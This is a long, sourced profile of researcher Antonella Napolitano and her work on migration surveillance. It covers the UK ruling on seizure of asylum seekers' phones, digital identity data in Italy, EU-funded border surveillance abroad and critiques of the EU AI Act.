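# Antonella Napolitano: career, research and views on surveillance technology and migration

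## Education, career and present work

Antonella Napolitano is an Italian researcher and policy adviser who studies how governments use technology on migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, whom she and her co-authors call "people on the move". She has worked for the Italian Coalition for Civil Liberties and Rights (CILD) and for Privacy International, a London charity. She is now independent and works with newsrooms and human rights groups.

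Her best-known research on migration consists of three reports, all listed in *Antonella Napolitano*, a profile by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. In 2019 she and four co-authors wrote a study for Data & Society, an American research institute, on the identity data that organisations collect from migrants in Italy, which can include biometric data such as fingerprints or face images. In 2023 she alone wrote a report for the human rights network EuroMed Rights on artificial intelligence and the EU's border externalisation, which means paying, equipping or persuading other countries to stop migrants before they reach the EU's border. One method is to transfer surveillance technology to those countries, as Computer Weekly described in *Digital surveillance tech facilitates 'arbitrary' border abuses* (2026). In 2025 she contributed to an International Detention Coalition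 report on technology in alternatives to detention (ATD), which are laws, policies or practices by which states refrain from detaining people for their migration status.

### From Bologna to CILD

Napolitano holds an M.A. in communication and media studies from the University of Bologna, and in 2005 she was a research fellow at Vassar College in New York State. The fullest account of her career is *Antonella Napolitano*, a 2024 speaker profile from the Berlin digital conference re:publica. It lists three books, on social networks, work and political communication, without titles or dates. The books also appear in re:publica's 2019 profile of the same title, so she had published all three by then.

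From 2010 to 2015 she was Europe editor of TechPresident, an online magazine about how technology affects politics and society. She covered political participation and civic technology, meaning digital tools that help citizens deal with public bodies and take part in public life. Global Impact Producers' *Antonella Napolitano*, an entry in a professional directory, lists her employer as Personal Democracy Media, the company behind the magazine.

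She also worked for Diritto di Sapere, an Italian organisation that campaigns for access to government information. Her role there is a little unclear, because re:publica lists her as project manager and the Open Government Partnership's *Antonella Napolitano* lists her as communication manager. She may have held both posts, but neither source gives dates. She has also been a consultant to businesses, governments and political parties, which most of her later profiles don't mention.

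Napolitano moved closer to her present field at CILD, where she was communications manager and also ran the programme on digital civil liberties. Her profiles give no dates for these posts, though she had left for Privacy International by 2019. CILD supports Italian civil society groups with policy analysis, advocacy, media strategy and public education. According to the coalition's *Migrations* page, its work ranges from migration and equality to the rule of law and "civil liberties in the digital age".

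In December 2015 CILD launched Open Migration, a website that aimed to improve public understanding of migration through data, fact-checking and long articles. It also covered technology, and in March 2017 it published a piece by Margie Cheesman on what big data could and could not do for refugees. Napolitano lists the site among her former workplaces on her Bluesky account. She is not among its sixty or so credited contributors, which fits a communications role better than a writing one. Mark Latonero, who is on that list, later led the 2019 identity study, according to Nexa's *Italy Case Study*.

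### Privacy International

Privacy International is a charity that investigates how governments and companies exploit data and technology, and campaigns against it. It regularly goes to court. In November 2026, for example, it reported a victory at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that hears complaints about surveillance. The government must now acknowledge whether it gave Apple a secret order affecting the security of the company's cloud services, according to Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*.

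In 2019 Napolitano was a policy officer there, working on cybersecurity and biometrics and with the charity's partner organisations abroad. She later became senior policy officer and network coordinator, responsible for relations with partners in Africa, Asia and Latin America. She also built up the charity's work on migration and surveillance technology. An older profile from Zašto ne, a Bosnian civic organisation, places the migration work before her time as network coordinator, but other profiles list the migration work and the coordinator role together under the senior post.

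The migration work was meant to give lawyers, advocates and aid organisations a clear picture of the technology that people on the move encounter at each stage of a journey. In 2022 the charity surveyed immigration lawyers, advocates and organisers. Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026), a guide published after Napolitano had left, gives a sense of how wide the field has become. It has chapters on drones, facial recognition and GPS tags, and on less familiar tools such as IMSI catchers, which imitate a phone mast to identify nearby phones. Other chapters cover collecting information from social media and scanning bones and teeth. Privacy International argues that the data these systems gather may be inaccurate and can still influence life-changing decisions.

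### The British case on migrants' phones

The guide's first chapter covers mobile phone extraction, the copying of data from a phone, which can include messages, photographs, browsing history, locations and health app data. Privacy International had studied the practice since 2017, and in March 2018 it complained about police use of extraction to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority. The regulator responded with a critical report. Privacy International then took part in a court case about the phones of asylum seekers, and Napolitano has since cited the case as an example of successful resistance to surveillance.

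Between April and November 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, had its officers search people who reached England by small boat and take their phones and SIM cards. The rules on copying changed as the months went by, and the High Court's *Order dated 14 October 2022* (2022) sets them out:

- Until 20 June 2020, officers were to copy everything on every phone wherever they could.
- From 20 June to 22 July, they were to copy only the previous 30 days of data.
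- From 22 July to 23 November, they kept the phones but copied nothing unless they had identified a "person of interest" on the boat. In that case they were to copy 30 days of data from the phone of every person who had been on board.

One Home Office unit continued making full copies of certain phones into November. The Home Office set no time limit for keeping phones it took before July, and kept those it took later for three months.

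Three asylum seekers, whom the court calls HM, MA and KH, challenged the policy by judicial review, in which an English court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. Markson (2022), in *Home Office unlawfully seized asylum seekers' mobile phones, High Court rules*, reported that officers in Dover had made all three hand over their phones and PINs.

Privacy International was an intervener in the case, which three asylum seekers had brought against the Home Secretary. In November 2021 a judge allowed it to submit written arguments and evidence. At the hearing in January 2022 the judges heard barristers for the asylum seekers and for the Home Secretary.

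In *R (HM and MA and KH) v Secretary of State*, Privacy International argued that phone extraction is a serious interference with privacy, which only strong reasons can justify, according to its own page on the case. It also argued that the European Convention on Human Rights requires an independent body to authorise each extraction beforehand, and that the Home Office had not shown that its extractions were necessary and proportionate. A witness statement explained to the judges how extraction works and how much it can reveal.

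By the time of the hearing, the Home Office had admitted that a secret, blanket policy of seizure was unlawful. The other issues, including human rights and data protection law, were still in dispute. According to Privacy International's *PI intervenes in judicial review to support asylum seekers*, the Home Office's lawyers never disputed that extraction seriously intrudes on privacy.

The court ruled for the claimants on 25 March 2022. According to its order that October, the Home Office's policy was unpublished, left officers no room to judge each case and had no lawful basis in data protection law, and the full downloads interfered disproportionately with private life. More fundamentally, the court found that the section of the Immigration Act 2016 that officers had relied on does not let them seize items found by searching a person. Officers had also acted unlawfully when they told people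 that the law obliged them to give up a PIN, under threat of criminal penalties.

The High Court therefore reached the result Privacy International had sought on proportionality, but its order made no declaration on prior authorisation. The Home Office had contested that argument, as 5 Essex Chambers, where two of the Home Office's lawyers practise, noted in *Alan Payne QC and Remi Reichhold act in a judicial review challenge*. The lack of a declaration matters for later cases because a rule of prior authorisation would bind the authorities even where they had published a careful policy.

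The judges also criticised how the Home Office had defended itself. Its lawyers had at first denied that a blanket policy existed, and the department apologised to the court in June 2021. The judges called the episode "a collective error of judgment" and a breach of the duty of candour, which obliges a public authority to help the court reach the right result.

The claimants settled their own compensation in private. The court ordered the Home Office to make all reasonable efforts to tell the other people affected about the judgment and to advise them to seek legal advice. The Home Office still held at least 439 phones because it could not identify their owners. It published the order on its website, as the court required, under the title *High Court Order on mobile phone policy* (2022).

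Markson put the number of phones at nearly 2,000, while Privacy International's *UK High Court orders groundbreaking redress for thousands of migrants* cites estimates that around 8,500 people could claim compensation. Part of the gap may be because the duty to notify extended to people whom officers had searched without finding a phone, and to seizures up to October 2022.

Napolitano mentioned the phone case in *AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. Asked how people on the move could protect themselves from surveillance, she objected that the question put the burden on them, and gave the case as an example of a legal challenge: "We challenged it in court and won." Her wording is loose, since three asylum seekers brought and won the challenge, with Privacy International's support. She said "we" as a former member of the charity's staff. The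 remark doesn't show what she herself did, and the charity's accounts of the case do not mention her.

She also claimed that this kind of technology "cannot be used in that way anymore". The judgment supports her if "that way" means taking every phone under an unpublished policy, but it did not end phone extraction at the border. Privacy International reports that the Home Office has since changed its policy several times and that seizures and extractions have continued, though in much lower numbers.

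### Independent work

Napolitano had left Privacy International by the spring of 2024, when she appeared at re:publica as an independent researcher. She and Fabio Chiusi of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, gave a talk there called "Against Automated Fortress Europe". They argued that AI would not solve the problems of migration policy and would entrench existing discrimination.

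Zašto ne's *Antonella Napolitano*, a newer profile than the one covering her time at Privacy International, describes her as an independent researcher, technology policy expert and "impact advisor" with more than twenty years' experience. An impact adviser helps a newsroom or campaign group plan how an investigation or report might change policy or practice. She also works on technology in welfare and reproductive rights, although the reports named in her profiles all concern migration. Tech Policy Press' *Antonella Napolitano*, a contributor page on an American policy site, also lists her as a research consultant to the International Detention Coalition.

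She is a forum member at the European Philanthropic Initiative for Migration (EPIM), a collaboration of funders working on migration and inclusion. The older Zašto ne profile lists her as a board member of Chayn, a nonprofit run by survivors of gender-based violence and their allies to support other survivors. The newer profile and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's biography of her don't mention Chayn. She may have left the board, but an omission from a short biography is weak evidence of that.

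## Identity data collected from migrants in Italy

The earliest of Napolitano's three migration reports, *Digital Identity in the Migration & Refugee Context* (2019), covers what happens to people's identity data once they reach Italy. Latonero, Hiatt and colleagues asked whether digital identity systems, which record who a person is and let organisations check it electronically, would help migrants and refugees there. They concluded that new systems would probably make existing problems worse unless governments and aid organisations put safeguards in place first.

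Napolitano and Latonero wrote the paper with Keith Hiatt, Giulia Clericetti and Melanie Penagos, and CILD supported the research as local partner. The five share credit for the whole text, so its arguments can't be attributed to Napolitano alone.

The authors interviewed refugees and migrants in Italy, along with local NGOs, government agencies and international organisations. Those who hand over data and those who collect it may describe the same registration quite differently, so it is useful to hear from both. Interviews can show how a procedure goes wrong and why someone would avoid it, but not what share of records contain errors or how many people stay away. The authors' conclusion about new systems is partly a forecast based on the identification procedures Italy already had.

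The interviews predate the Covid-19 pandemic, which made digital technology harder to avoid in daily life. *Digital Footprints*, a 2024 conference paper, returned to the subject with interviews at several Italian sites in 2023 and 2024. The interviewees were a similar range of people, including migrants, NGO workers and legal advisers.

### From the port to the asylum claim

Officials often collect biometric data as soon as people arrive. *Pozzallo e Cifali* (2023), a report by ASGI, an Italian association of immigration lawyers, describes the procedure at Pozzallo, a Sicilian town with a "hotspot" (a centre where the authorities screen and identify people soon after they land). A doctor first examines the passengers and authorises them to disembark, and local doctors screen them again on the quay. The police then identify them in the presence of cultural mediators, who interpret between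 migrants and officials.

ASGI learned this sequence from local officials, so it may describe the intended procedure better than the actual one. The centre was overcrowded when ASGI visited, with 290 people in 230 places.

Italy has opened more hotspots since then. The Asylum Information Database's *Preliminary checks of third country nationals upon arrival* counts thirteen in operation, which the interior ministry confirmed in February 2025. On 31 May that year, they held 12 people in Sicily and 78 in Calabria. Overcrowding is therefore intermittent and can't fully explain poor consent.

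The fingerprints go into Eurodac, a database that the EU created in 2000 to help work out which member state must examine an asylum claim. If someone lands in Sicily and later applies for asylum in Germany, a match can lead the German authorities to send that person back to Italy, which gives some people a strong reason to refuse fingerprinting.

When migrants refuse to give their fingerprints, officials may first try "counselling", which means persuading them to do so voluntarily. According to the European Data Journalism Network's *Power imbalances and freedom of consent in migration management*, officials sometimes turn to coercion if persuasion fails. The article also cites cases documented by Amnesty International in which authorities detained migrants until their fingerprints healed.

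Eurodac's purpose has also shifted from sorting asylum claims towards controlling movement, including the return of people who are in the EU without authorisation (Celoria and Ferraris, 2024). *Managing migration through data* (Jacob, 2025) examines the database's expansion, which now extends to facial images. This makes consent a harder problem than it was in 2019, because even a careful explanation at the port can't cover uses that lawmakers add years later.

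After the police, new arrivals meet organisations that offer food, shelter, legal advice or medical care, and many of these keep their own records. By the time a person lodges an asylum claim, several bodies may hold records about them that differ.

### Wrong and inconsistent records

Latonero and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic bias" for problems in how officials classify vulnerable groups and for inconsistencies in how organisations record identity. For example, if a police officer registers a 17-year-old boy as an adult and a charity later records his correct age, he may lose legal protections for children, and the mismatch may make him look dishonest when he applies for asylum.

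A digital identity system could help or harm a migrant whose age a police officer has recorded wrongly. If the system held his correct age, he could prove it everywhere and the conflicting records would matter less. If it copied the officer's mistake into every later file, he would have to persuade many more offices. *Digital identity in the migration & refugee context* leans towards the second outcome, arguing that technology adds a further layer to existing procedures and may deepen their bias and imbalances of power. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how easily people can correct a record, which depends on law and office routine as much as software.

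More recent work suggests that migrants' records are less unified than a single central file. Canzutti and Tazzioli (2023), in *Digital–Nondigital Assemblages*, argue that borders work through a mixture of digital and paper records, and they criticise researchers for paying too much attention to new technology. Tazzioli (2025), in *Which Data Am I?*, discusses the "data double", a copy of a person that institutions assemble from separate pieces of data, and describes migrants' subjectivities as "scattered". This fits the inconsistent records in the 2019 study. It also suggests that migrants may suffer both when offices connect their data too readily and when they fail to connect it.

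### Consent and cultural mediators

Latonero and colleagues found that migrants were exchanging identity data for resources without informed consent, which requires that a person understand what will happen to their data and be free to agree or refuse. People who have just landed are vulnerable and overwhelmed, and those who need shelter are unlikely to object to a form. Language barriers also make it difficult to explain their privacy rights.

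The study treats police identification and registration for aid as parts of one process. This makes sense from the migrant's point of view, but the two raise different problems. EU law obliges governments to take fingerprints for Eurodac, so better information at the port can make the procedure fairer but not voluntary. Aid organisations have more discretion and can ask for less information or help people who decline to answer.

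People who mistrust and fear a system may avoid it even when they need it. The European Data Journalism Network reports an example from Stefania Milan, a professor of new media at the University of Amsterdam. During the pandemic, migrants tended to stay away from hospitals, and some who caught the virus did not seek a test or treatment, so they were missing from the official case count.

Latonero and colleagues saw cultural mediators as well placed to build trust. A mediator may be the only person in the room who understands both the official's question and the migrant's reason for not wanting to answer it. They recommended that employers train mediators in data protection, privacy and informed consent, and called for national and international guidelines for mediators' work.

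The Italian Red Cross's *Linee Guida Operative su Mediazione Culturale e Tratta nell'Hotspot di Lampedusa* (2026) sets out rules for cultural mediators on the island of Lampedusa. Mediators help during identification and medical triage, and help migrants prepare for legal advice. They must be neutral, keep what they hear confidential and respect informed consent. They watch for signs of vulnerability and refer people to specialists, but must not investigate.

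That last rule addresses a difficulty in the 2019 proposal. A mediator who stands beside a police officer can easily look like part of the police, and migrants will trust the mediator less if their answers end up in a file. The guidelines clearly separate the two roles, but they are one organisation's rules for one hotspot, with human trafficking as a main concern, and fall well short of the national standard the proposal called for.

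### Data protection among aid organisations

Latonero and colleagues also found that organisations collected identity data inconsistently and varied widely in their privacy practices. If two charities help the same migrant, one may therefore handle their data much less carefully than the other, and the migrant has no practical way of knowing beforehand which charity is more careful.

Aid workers' notes about migrants can harm them even if nobody steals the notes. *Red Cross issues recommendations for digital ID in humanitarian sector*, a 2021 article in the trade publication Biometric Update, quotes an operations manager at a humanitarian NGO who warned that "it might be dangerous to have information about people's journeys". Authorities may use a record of the route to argue that someone should have sought asylum in a country they passed through earlier. In the report covered by the article,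 the Red Cross asked organisations to record as little data as possible.

Funders are partly responsible because they can require charities to gather data on the people they help. Latonero and colleagues asked funders to re-examine all such requirements and consider paying for safer collection methods. They recommended a technical security audit for any organisation that uses technology on migrants' data, along with a human rights impact assessment, which examines how a project may affect people's rights, ideally before the project starts. They urged NGOs to get more training, and urged other civil society groups to monitor new identity systems and press for ways to obtain redress.

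These proposals are sensible, but they require money and staff time that a small charity can't easily find. The recommendation to funders is probably the most important, since an NGO that depends on a grant has little power to refuse the donor's reporting rules.

### The case for digital identity

The strongest reason to build digital identity systems is that life is very hard without proof of identity. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, points out that people who lack it may be unable to get a job, housing, a mobile phone or a bank account. In *Digital Identity*, a report for the Red Cross, Khoury (2023) describes similar obstacles along migration routes, where people may have to prove who they are before they receive aid.

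Biometric records are attractive for identifying migrants because, unlike passports, they cannot be lost or confiscated. In an article for Open Migration, the researcher Margie Cheesman described how iris scans in refugee camps could give unaccompanied children lasting proof that they exist. Shared records could also carry a person's medical history or help reunite families. Cheesman considered the security of private data the most important ethical concern.

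Latonero and colleagues accepted that digital identity could bring benefits, but argued that officials first needed better evidence about bureaucratic harm, privacy and consent, and then safeguards based on that evidence. They did not consider faster execution of existing policy an adequate goal, given the political climate in Italy and elsewhere in the EU.

The order they propose is right for biometric data in particular, since a person can replace a stolen password but not a fingerprint. But delay harms people who can't rent a room or open an account in the meantime. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for a compulsory central database than for a modest scheme that people can leave.

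Proof of identity would solve only part of the problem in Italy, because a new credential on a phone is of little use to someone who can't get through the website that asks for it. *Raccomandazioni per l'inclusione digitale* (2023), by the Rome refugee charity Centro Astalli, reports a steady rise since 2020 in requests for help with digital services. In 2022 the charity helped 500 refugees who lacked the skills or equipment to use them. *Digitalizzazione escludente* (2025), by the Italian digital rights group Hermes Center, argues that public websites shut out foreigners who may need welfare services most. It adds that Italy has no national statistics on foreigners' digital literacy.

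### Digital wallets

Two days after the study came out, Adrian Gropper raised it on a mailing list for designers of digital credentials, in a thread included in a message from Flynn (2019). Gropper had skimmed the study and seen no mention of "self-sovereign identity", an approach in which people hold and control their own credentials. Gropper wondered how many of the problems the study described were being solved by the designers, and asked, "Are we at risk of making things worse?"

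Digital wallets have since put part of that approach into practice. A wallet is usually a phone app that stores electronic versions of official documents. Its owner can choose which details to share, for example proving their age without giving their address. In *Digital Identity and Migration*, Cheesman (2026) examines three wallet schemes and draws on fieldwork with migrants in Kenya and Germany. The results apply to Italy only indirectly, but Italy must introduce one of the three, the EU Digital Identity Wallet.

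Member states are due to offer the EU wallet by the end of 2026, and the EU wants it to be available to 80% of citizens by 2030. Users need a recent smartphone and an electronic ID from an EU country. Cheesman concludes that these requirements exclude all non-EU migrants, whatever their legal status. This seems too strong, because the scheme is open to legal residents and some will have the necessary ID. The requirements are still a barrier for asylum seekers without recognised papers, and one migrant in the research said the wallet is "not for people like me".

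The finding confirms part of the 2019 forecast. The EU wallet gives its users more privacy, but it depends on officials' earlier decisions about who gets an identity document. Users also have less control over what they share when an official or a landlord can insist on seeing everything.

A wallet can also be used directly to enforce immigration rules. The think tank Labour Together proposed a compulsory "BritCard" that employers and landlords in the United Kingdom would use to check whether someone may work or rent a home. Cheesman warns that migrants could not avoid such a system even in basic transactions, and that the rules on sharing their data were unclear.

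The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and a technology company, Gravity, launched the third scheme, DIGID, in 2019 for people whom other systems leave out. The Kenya Red Cross tried it in Nairobi and Dadaab so that people without official ID could receive cash aid, and gave printed QR codes to those without smartphones. A later version stored medical records for people who moved between clinics.

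DIGID addressed several of the objections in the Italian study but never expanded beyond its pilots. Cheesman attributes this to short funding cycles, a lack of government rules and too little support from the large aid organisations, whose data systems did not connect. Refugees could use the wallet to collect aid, but it did not get them a bank account or a job.

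## EU-funded surveillance outside the EU, and the EU AI Act

In July 2023 EuroMed Rights published Napolitano's report *Artificial Intelligence: The New Frontier of the EU's Border Externalisation Strategy*. It concerns migrants whom the EU pays other governments to stop on the way to Europe, whereas those in the Italian study had already arrived. Napolitano was by then an independent researcher, according to EuroMed Rights' *The (human) cost of Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance technology in migration*. In September 2023 EuroMed Rights added a fact sheet on five North African countries. Napolitano's September 2025 article on the subject for the Heinrich Böll Foundation also covers the Sahel and the Western Balkans.

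### From development aid to police equipment

Napolitano's argument starts with the EU's aid budgets. In 2015 the EU and other donors set up an Emergency Trust Fund for Africa, worth about €5 billion, to address the causes of irregular migration. The European Development Fund, an aid budget, supplied 73% of the money, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*. The Trust Fund stopped committing money to new projects in 2021, and the EU now draws on a much larger instrument called NDICI-Global Europe. Napolitano puts its total at €79.5 billion, but this covers many kinds of foreign aid, so it shows very little about how much the EU spends on surveillance.

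Some of the aid goes to police and border forces. European funders buy them equipment such as drones and biometric databases, and European officers train them. Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, has expanded its work abroad as its budget has grown from €142 million in 2015 to €922 million in 2024. It also pays for "risk analysis cells" inside the border agencies of eight West African countries. These offices collect and analyse data and share it with Frontex, according to borderline-europe's *Exporting Borders*.

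The EU also uses aid, and in the Western Balkans the prospect of membership, to press governments to stop people from leaving or to take back those it deports. These governments can bargain too, because the EU depends on their cooperation. Napolitano writes that both sides use people on the move as "pawns".

Police can use the equipment for other purposes, such as tracking protesters' phones with a device supplied to catch smugglers. Napolitano argues that the EU is therefore strengthening the security forces of fragile and authoritarian states, at the expense of protesters and journalists as well as migrants. EuroMed Rights has maintained this view in *Nouvelles technologies et décès aux frontières* (2026), which describes North Africa and the Middle East as a testing ground for migration control and links the technology to political surveillance.

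Responsibility for EU-funded surveillance outside the EU is hard to assign, since the EU pays, a member state or a company may run the project, and a foreign police force uses the equipment. For example, the EU bought a wiretapping system for an investigation agency in Bosnia and Herzegovina. When Privacy International asked the European Commission how it had assessed the risks, the Commission replied that the contract covered only the purchase and that the Bosnian authorities were responsible for the rest.

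Published contracts and project plans confirm much of what the EU bought. It is harder to establish how the police used it, and the evidence for that varies a lot from country to country.

### Libya, Niger and Senegal

In July 2017 the Trust Fund adopted a €46 million programme for border control in Libya, with extra money from Italy, according to EU Neighbours South's *EU adopts €46 million programme to support integrated migration and border management* (2017). The EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa's project page, *Support to Integrated border and migration management in Libya*, lists a contract of €42,223,927 with the Italian interior ministry, which matches the figure of more than €42 million in Napolitano's article. The Trust Fund lists another €15 million for a second phase.

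The money was for surveillance at sea, control of the desert border, and search and rescue, and it bought patrol boats, vehicles and satellite radios. Frontex also trained Libya's coastal security force, including in how to take fingerprints from children and secure evidence from electronic devices. According to Privacy International's *Complaint to the European Ombudsman under Article 228 TFEU* (2021), the risk assessment for the course did not cover the possibility that the training might contribute to abuse. The complaint cites evidence that Libyan authorities shot at or beat migrants on boats, and reports of rape and torture in detention camps. This violence is well documented, but the complaint gives no example of Libyan officers misusing personal data, so the danger to privacy is an inference.

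In Niger, the Trust Fund allocated €11.5 million for surveillance drones, cameras, software, a wiretapping centre and an IMSI catcher, a device that imitates a phone mast. Privacy International took the figure from the Trust Fund's project plan. Napolitano gives no separate price for the IMSI catcher.

The Nigerien authorities were cracking down on activists at the time, and Privacy International argued that the country's surveillance law lacked essential safeguards. That was reason enough for EU officials to examine the project closely. But neither Privacy International nor Napolitano identifies anyone the police tracked with the device, so the risk here is also inferred.

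Such equipment would be hard to limit to migration purposes in Niger. The Trust Fund also paid for a counter-terrorism investigation team there, modelled on an earlier team that worked against migrant smuggling, according to *ECI CT Niger*, a project page from the Spanish public body FIAP.

Senegal is the clearest example of security forces using EU support against protesters. Napolitano cites a February 2024 Al Jazeera report that the government had used a special security unit to suppress protests violently. The unit was meant to fight cross-border crime near Mali, and a €74 million Trust Fund project had created, equipped and trained it. That money was for the whole Sahel, so the Senegalese unit presumably received only a share.

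The EU has continued to work with Senegal's security forces. *Programme operationnel Conjoint* (2024), a project document that the civil liberties group Statewatch put online, sets out a separate programme to strengthen the forces' intelligence work and their fight against migrant smuggling.

Napolitano's article also covers a media investigation from May 2024 into the expulsion of Black people to the desert in Morocco, Mauritania and Tunisia. Some of those expelled had legal status in the country where the authorities seized them. The journalists used tender documents and images to match vehicles from the round-ups to vehicles that European countries had supplied, which is strong evidence that this equipment was used in the abuses.

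The evidence on surveillance tools is weaker. In April 2019 CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, ran a course for 20 members of Algeria's National Gendarmerie, a rural police force. Trainers advised them to set up fake social media profiles and to post often, including outside working hours, to avoid detection. Algeria was having mass protests at the time, and networks of fake accounts later spread propaganda and reported democracy activists to the platforms. Privacy International acknowledged it had no indication that anyone from the course had organised those networks.

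According to the French investigative outlet Disclose (2022), the EU paid for software that extracts data from phones, along with computers and training, for the Moroccan police. This proves that the police had the means to spy on journalists, but not that they used the software to do so. Such training is also cheap. Privacy International's *Revealed* puts the cost of one counter-terrorism training partnership with six countries, including Algeria and Morocco, at just under €6.5 million.

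Napolitano's wording has become firmer. EuroMed Rights' 2023 fact sheet refers to "potential misuse" of spyware, while in 2025 she wrote that authorities had "reportedly" used EU-supplied technology against popular movements, journalists and human rights defenders. The Senegalese and Moroccan cases, which came to light between the two texts, justify greater alarm about EU support for security forces, but they add little evidence about spyware, since one concerns an armed unit and the other vehicles.

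### How much of the evidence concerns AI

Very little of this evidence is about AI, despite the title of the 2023 report. The fact sheet names no AI system in any of the five countries. It covers aerial surveillance and biometric identity systems in Morocco, surveillance software in Algeria and training in digital evidence in Egypt. The closest examples to AI are in the complaint, which includes a training slide on predictive analytics in Algeria and number-plate cameras on Ukraine's borders with Belarus and Moldova. Biometric databases may use machine learning to match faces or fingerprints, but neither Napolitano's article nor the complaint shows that the databases in these projects did.

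Napolitano may not attach much weight to the label "AI". *Against Automated Fortress Europe*, the abstract of her 2024 re:publica talk with Chiusi, puts both "AI" and "intelligent" in quotation marks. In *AI at Europe's Borders*, their joint interview with netzpolitik.org, Chiusi called the notion of AI "fundamentally vague" and preferred to study automated decision-making, which includes the politics around a system as well as its software.

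AI is easier to find at the EU's own borders and in its research projects. Chiusi described migration-forecasting systems, experimental lie detectors, and ROBORDER, a project to develop swarms of surveillance robots for the air and sea. Experts told Euronews (2025) that 12 EU states were testing automated or AI-powered border systems.

The mismatch makes the report's title misleading but does much less damage to its argument, because a wiretapping centre can endanger a journalist without any AI. The mismatch still matters for policy, since a law on AI will not cover most of the equipment Napolitano describes.

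### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In September 2019 Privacy International wrote to the Commission about the Trust Fund. The Commission replied that there was "no obligation or need" to assess the effect of its projects on data protection. Between August and November 2019 Privacy International also asked several EU bodies for their documents on surveillance projects and received no human rights impact assessment from any of them.

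On 19 October 2021, Privacy International and five other organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. (Napolitano's article counts five organisations in total, but the complaint lists six.) The organisations argued that the Commission, Frontex, CEPOL and the EU's diplomatic service had a duty to assess human rights risks before giving other countries surveillance equipment or training. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the Trust Fund.

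The Commission answered that no law required such an assessment and that it took human rights into account in other ways. Its experts reviewed each project plan, and a committee of donors then had to approve it. The Commission could also suspend funding if a government violated human rights, although it considered governments mainly responsible for preventing violations. It had earlier told one of the complainants that the Trust Fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools after a project ended.

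O'Reilly disagreed that these measures were enough. Her staff reviewed 20 projects, and only three of the plans they examined identified a concrete risk to human rights and proposed a suitable way to reduce it. Another plan simply proposed "assessing human rights risks". The donors' committee could have as little as five working days to study a plan. O'Reilly also noted that suspending funds came too late to prevent abuse, and that suspending transfers of technology did not seem possible.

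Her decision of 28 November 2022 was fairly mild. She found "shortcomings" because the Commission could not demonstrate a coherent approach to assessing human rights impacts. She closed the case by suggesting that future Trust Fund projects have a human rights impact assessment, either in a separate document or in a distinct section of the plan. She did not rule on whether the EU should have supplied the surveillance technology.

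The complainants described the result more strongly. The charity Privacy International reported in *EU Watchdog Finds Commission Failed to Protect Human Rights* that the Commission had failed to take the measures necessary to protect human rights, and Napolitano's article gives a similar summary. The decision does support the complainants' main point, since officials who haven't assessed a risk can't show that they took it seriously.

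The decision's practical weakness was that it concerned future trust funds, when the one for Africa had already stopped funding new projects and the EU had moved on to NDICI-Global Europe. O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, met the same problem again when she examined the EU's 2023 migration agreement with Tunisia. The Commission told her that it did not have to carry out a human rights impact assessment before signing a memorandum of understanding. She asked it to publish criteria for suspending funds, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission failure to inform public*. Paulic's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission for not publishing a proper human rights assessment* reports that the Commission took note of her suggestions and restated its commitment to transparency.

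In a separate case about Libya, the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had restricted a requester's access to the documents behind its statement that its projects did no harm. In September 2024 the EU's auditors concluded that the Trust Fund still did not properly address human rights risks, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The European Commission (2024) welcomed their report and defended the fund as innovative and flexible. The complaint led to official criticism, but there is little sign that it changed how the Commission approves projects.

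Napolitano distinguishes human rights impact assessments, which are only recommended, from data protection impact assessments, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires for high-risk uses of personal data. That requirement is of limited help here because it applies to whoever decides how to use the data, which in these projects is usually a foreign authority outside the regulation's reach. A binding duty on the funder, as the complainants wanted, would fill this gap.

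### The "two-tier system"

In the netzpolitik.org interview, Napolitano criticised the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for those it classes as high-risk. She objected that it allows several dangerous systems for national security and border control. She said this "creates a two-tier system", in which authorities can use technologies on people coming to Europe that they cannot use on EU citizens.

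The Act's rules depend mostly on an AI system's purpose and setting, not on the nationality of the people it is used on. Article 2 exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, even when it is used on citizens. In migration, asylum and border control, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III include tools that assess whether a traveller poses a risk and tools that help officials examine asylum claims. Authorities may use these tools if the tools meet the Act's requirements.

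Her claim is partly right about lie detectors, but it goes too far. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban AI lie detectors at the border, but classes them as high-risk. It treats police lie detectors the same way, and the police may question citizens too. An EU citizen therefore has better protection in a job interview than in a police station, and the police station is the fairer comparison with a border post.

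Her claim is more convincing as a description of the Act's effects. Only foreigners apply for asylum or a visa, so they bear the consequences when the rules for those procedures are weak. Authorities must register high-risk migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, which makes it harder for a lawyer to find out that one was used on a client. The same secrecy applies to police systems.

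The Act's timetable supports her argument better than its list of bans does. The Act gives the EU's large migration and security databases, including the fingerprint database Eurodac, until the end of 2030 to comply if they are in service before August 2027. Most other high-risk systems must comply well before then. Several of the databases exist to hold data on people from outside the EU, so the delay mainly affects foreigners.

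The Act also does little about the projects in her 2023 report. It generally covers AI that companies sell or authorities use in the EU, and AI whose results someone uses there. If an EU project supplied software to the police in Niger for use only in Niger, the Act would normally not apply. The EU could fund a system abroad that the Act bans in the EU. This gap is arguably larger, at least for people who never reach Europe, than the one Napolitano criticised in the interview.

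### Frontex and rescue at sea

Napolitano and Chiusi also questioned whether surveillance of the Mediterranean saves lives. Napolitano said that Frontex has a large budget and sophisticated technology for spotting boats in distress, yet often fails to help, and cited two shipwrecks in 2023, near Pylos in Greece and Cutro in Italy. When she asked what the technology was for, Chiusi replied that it was "certainly not to save lives."

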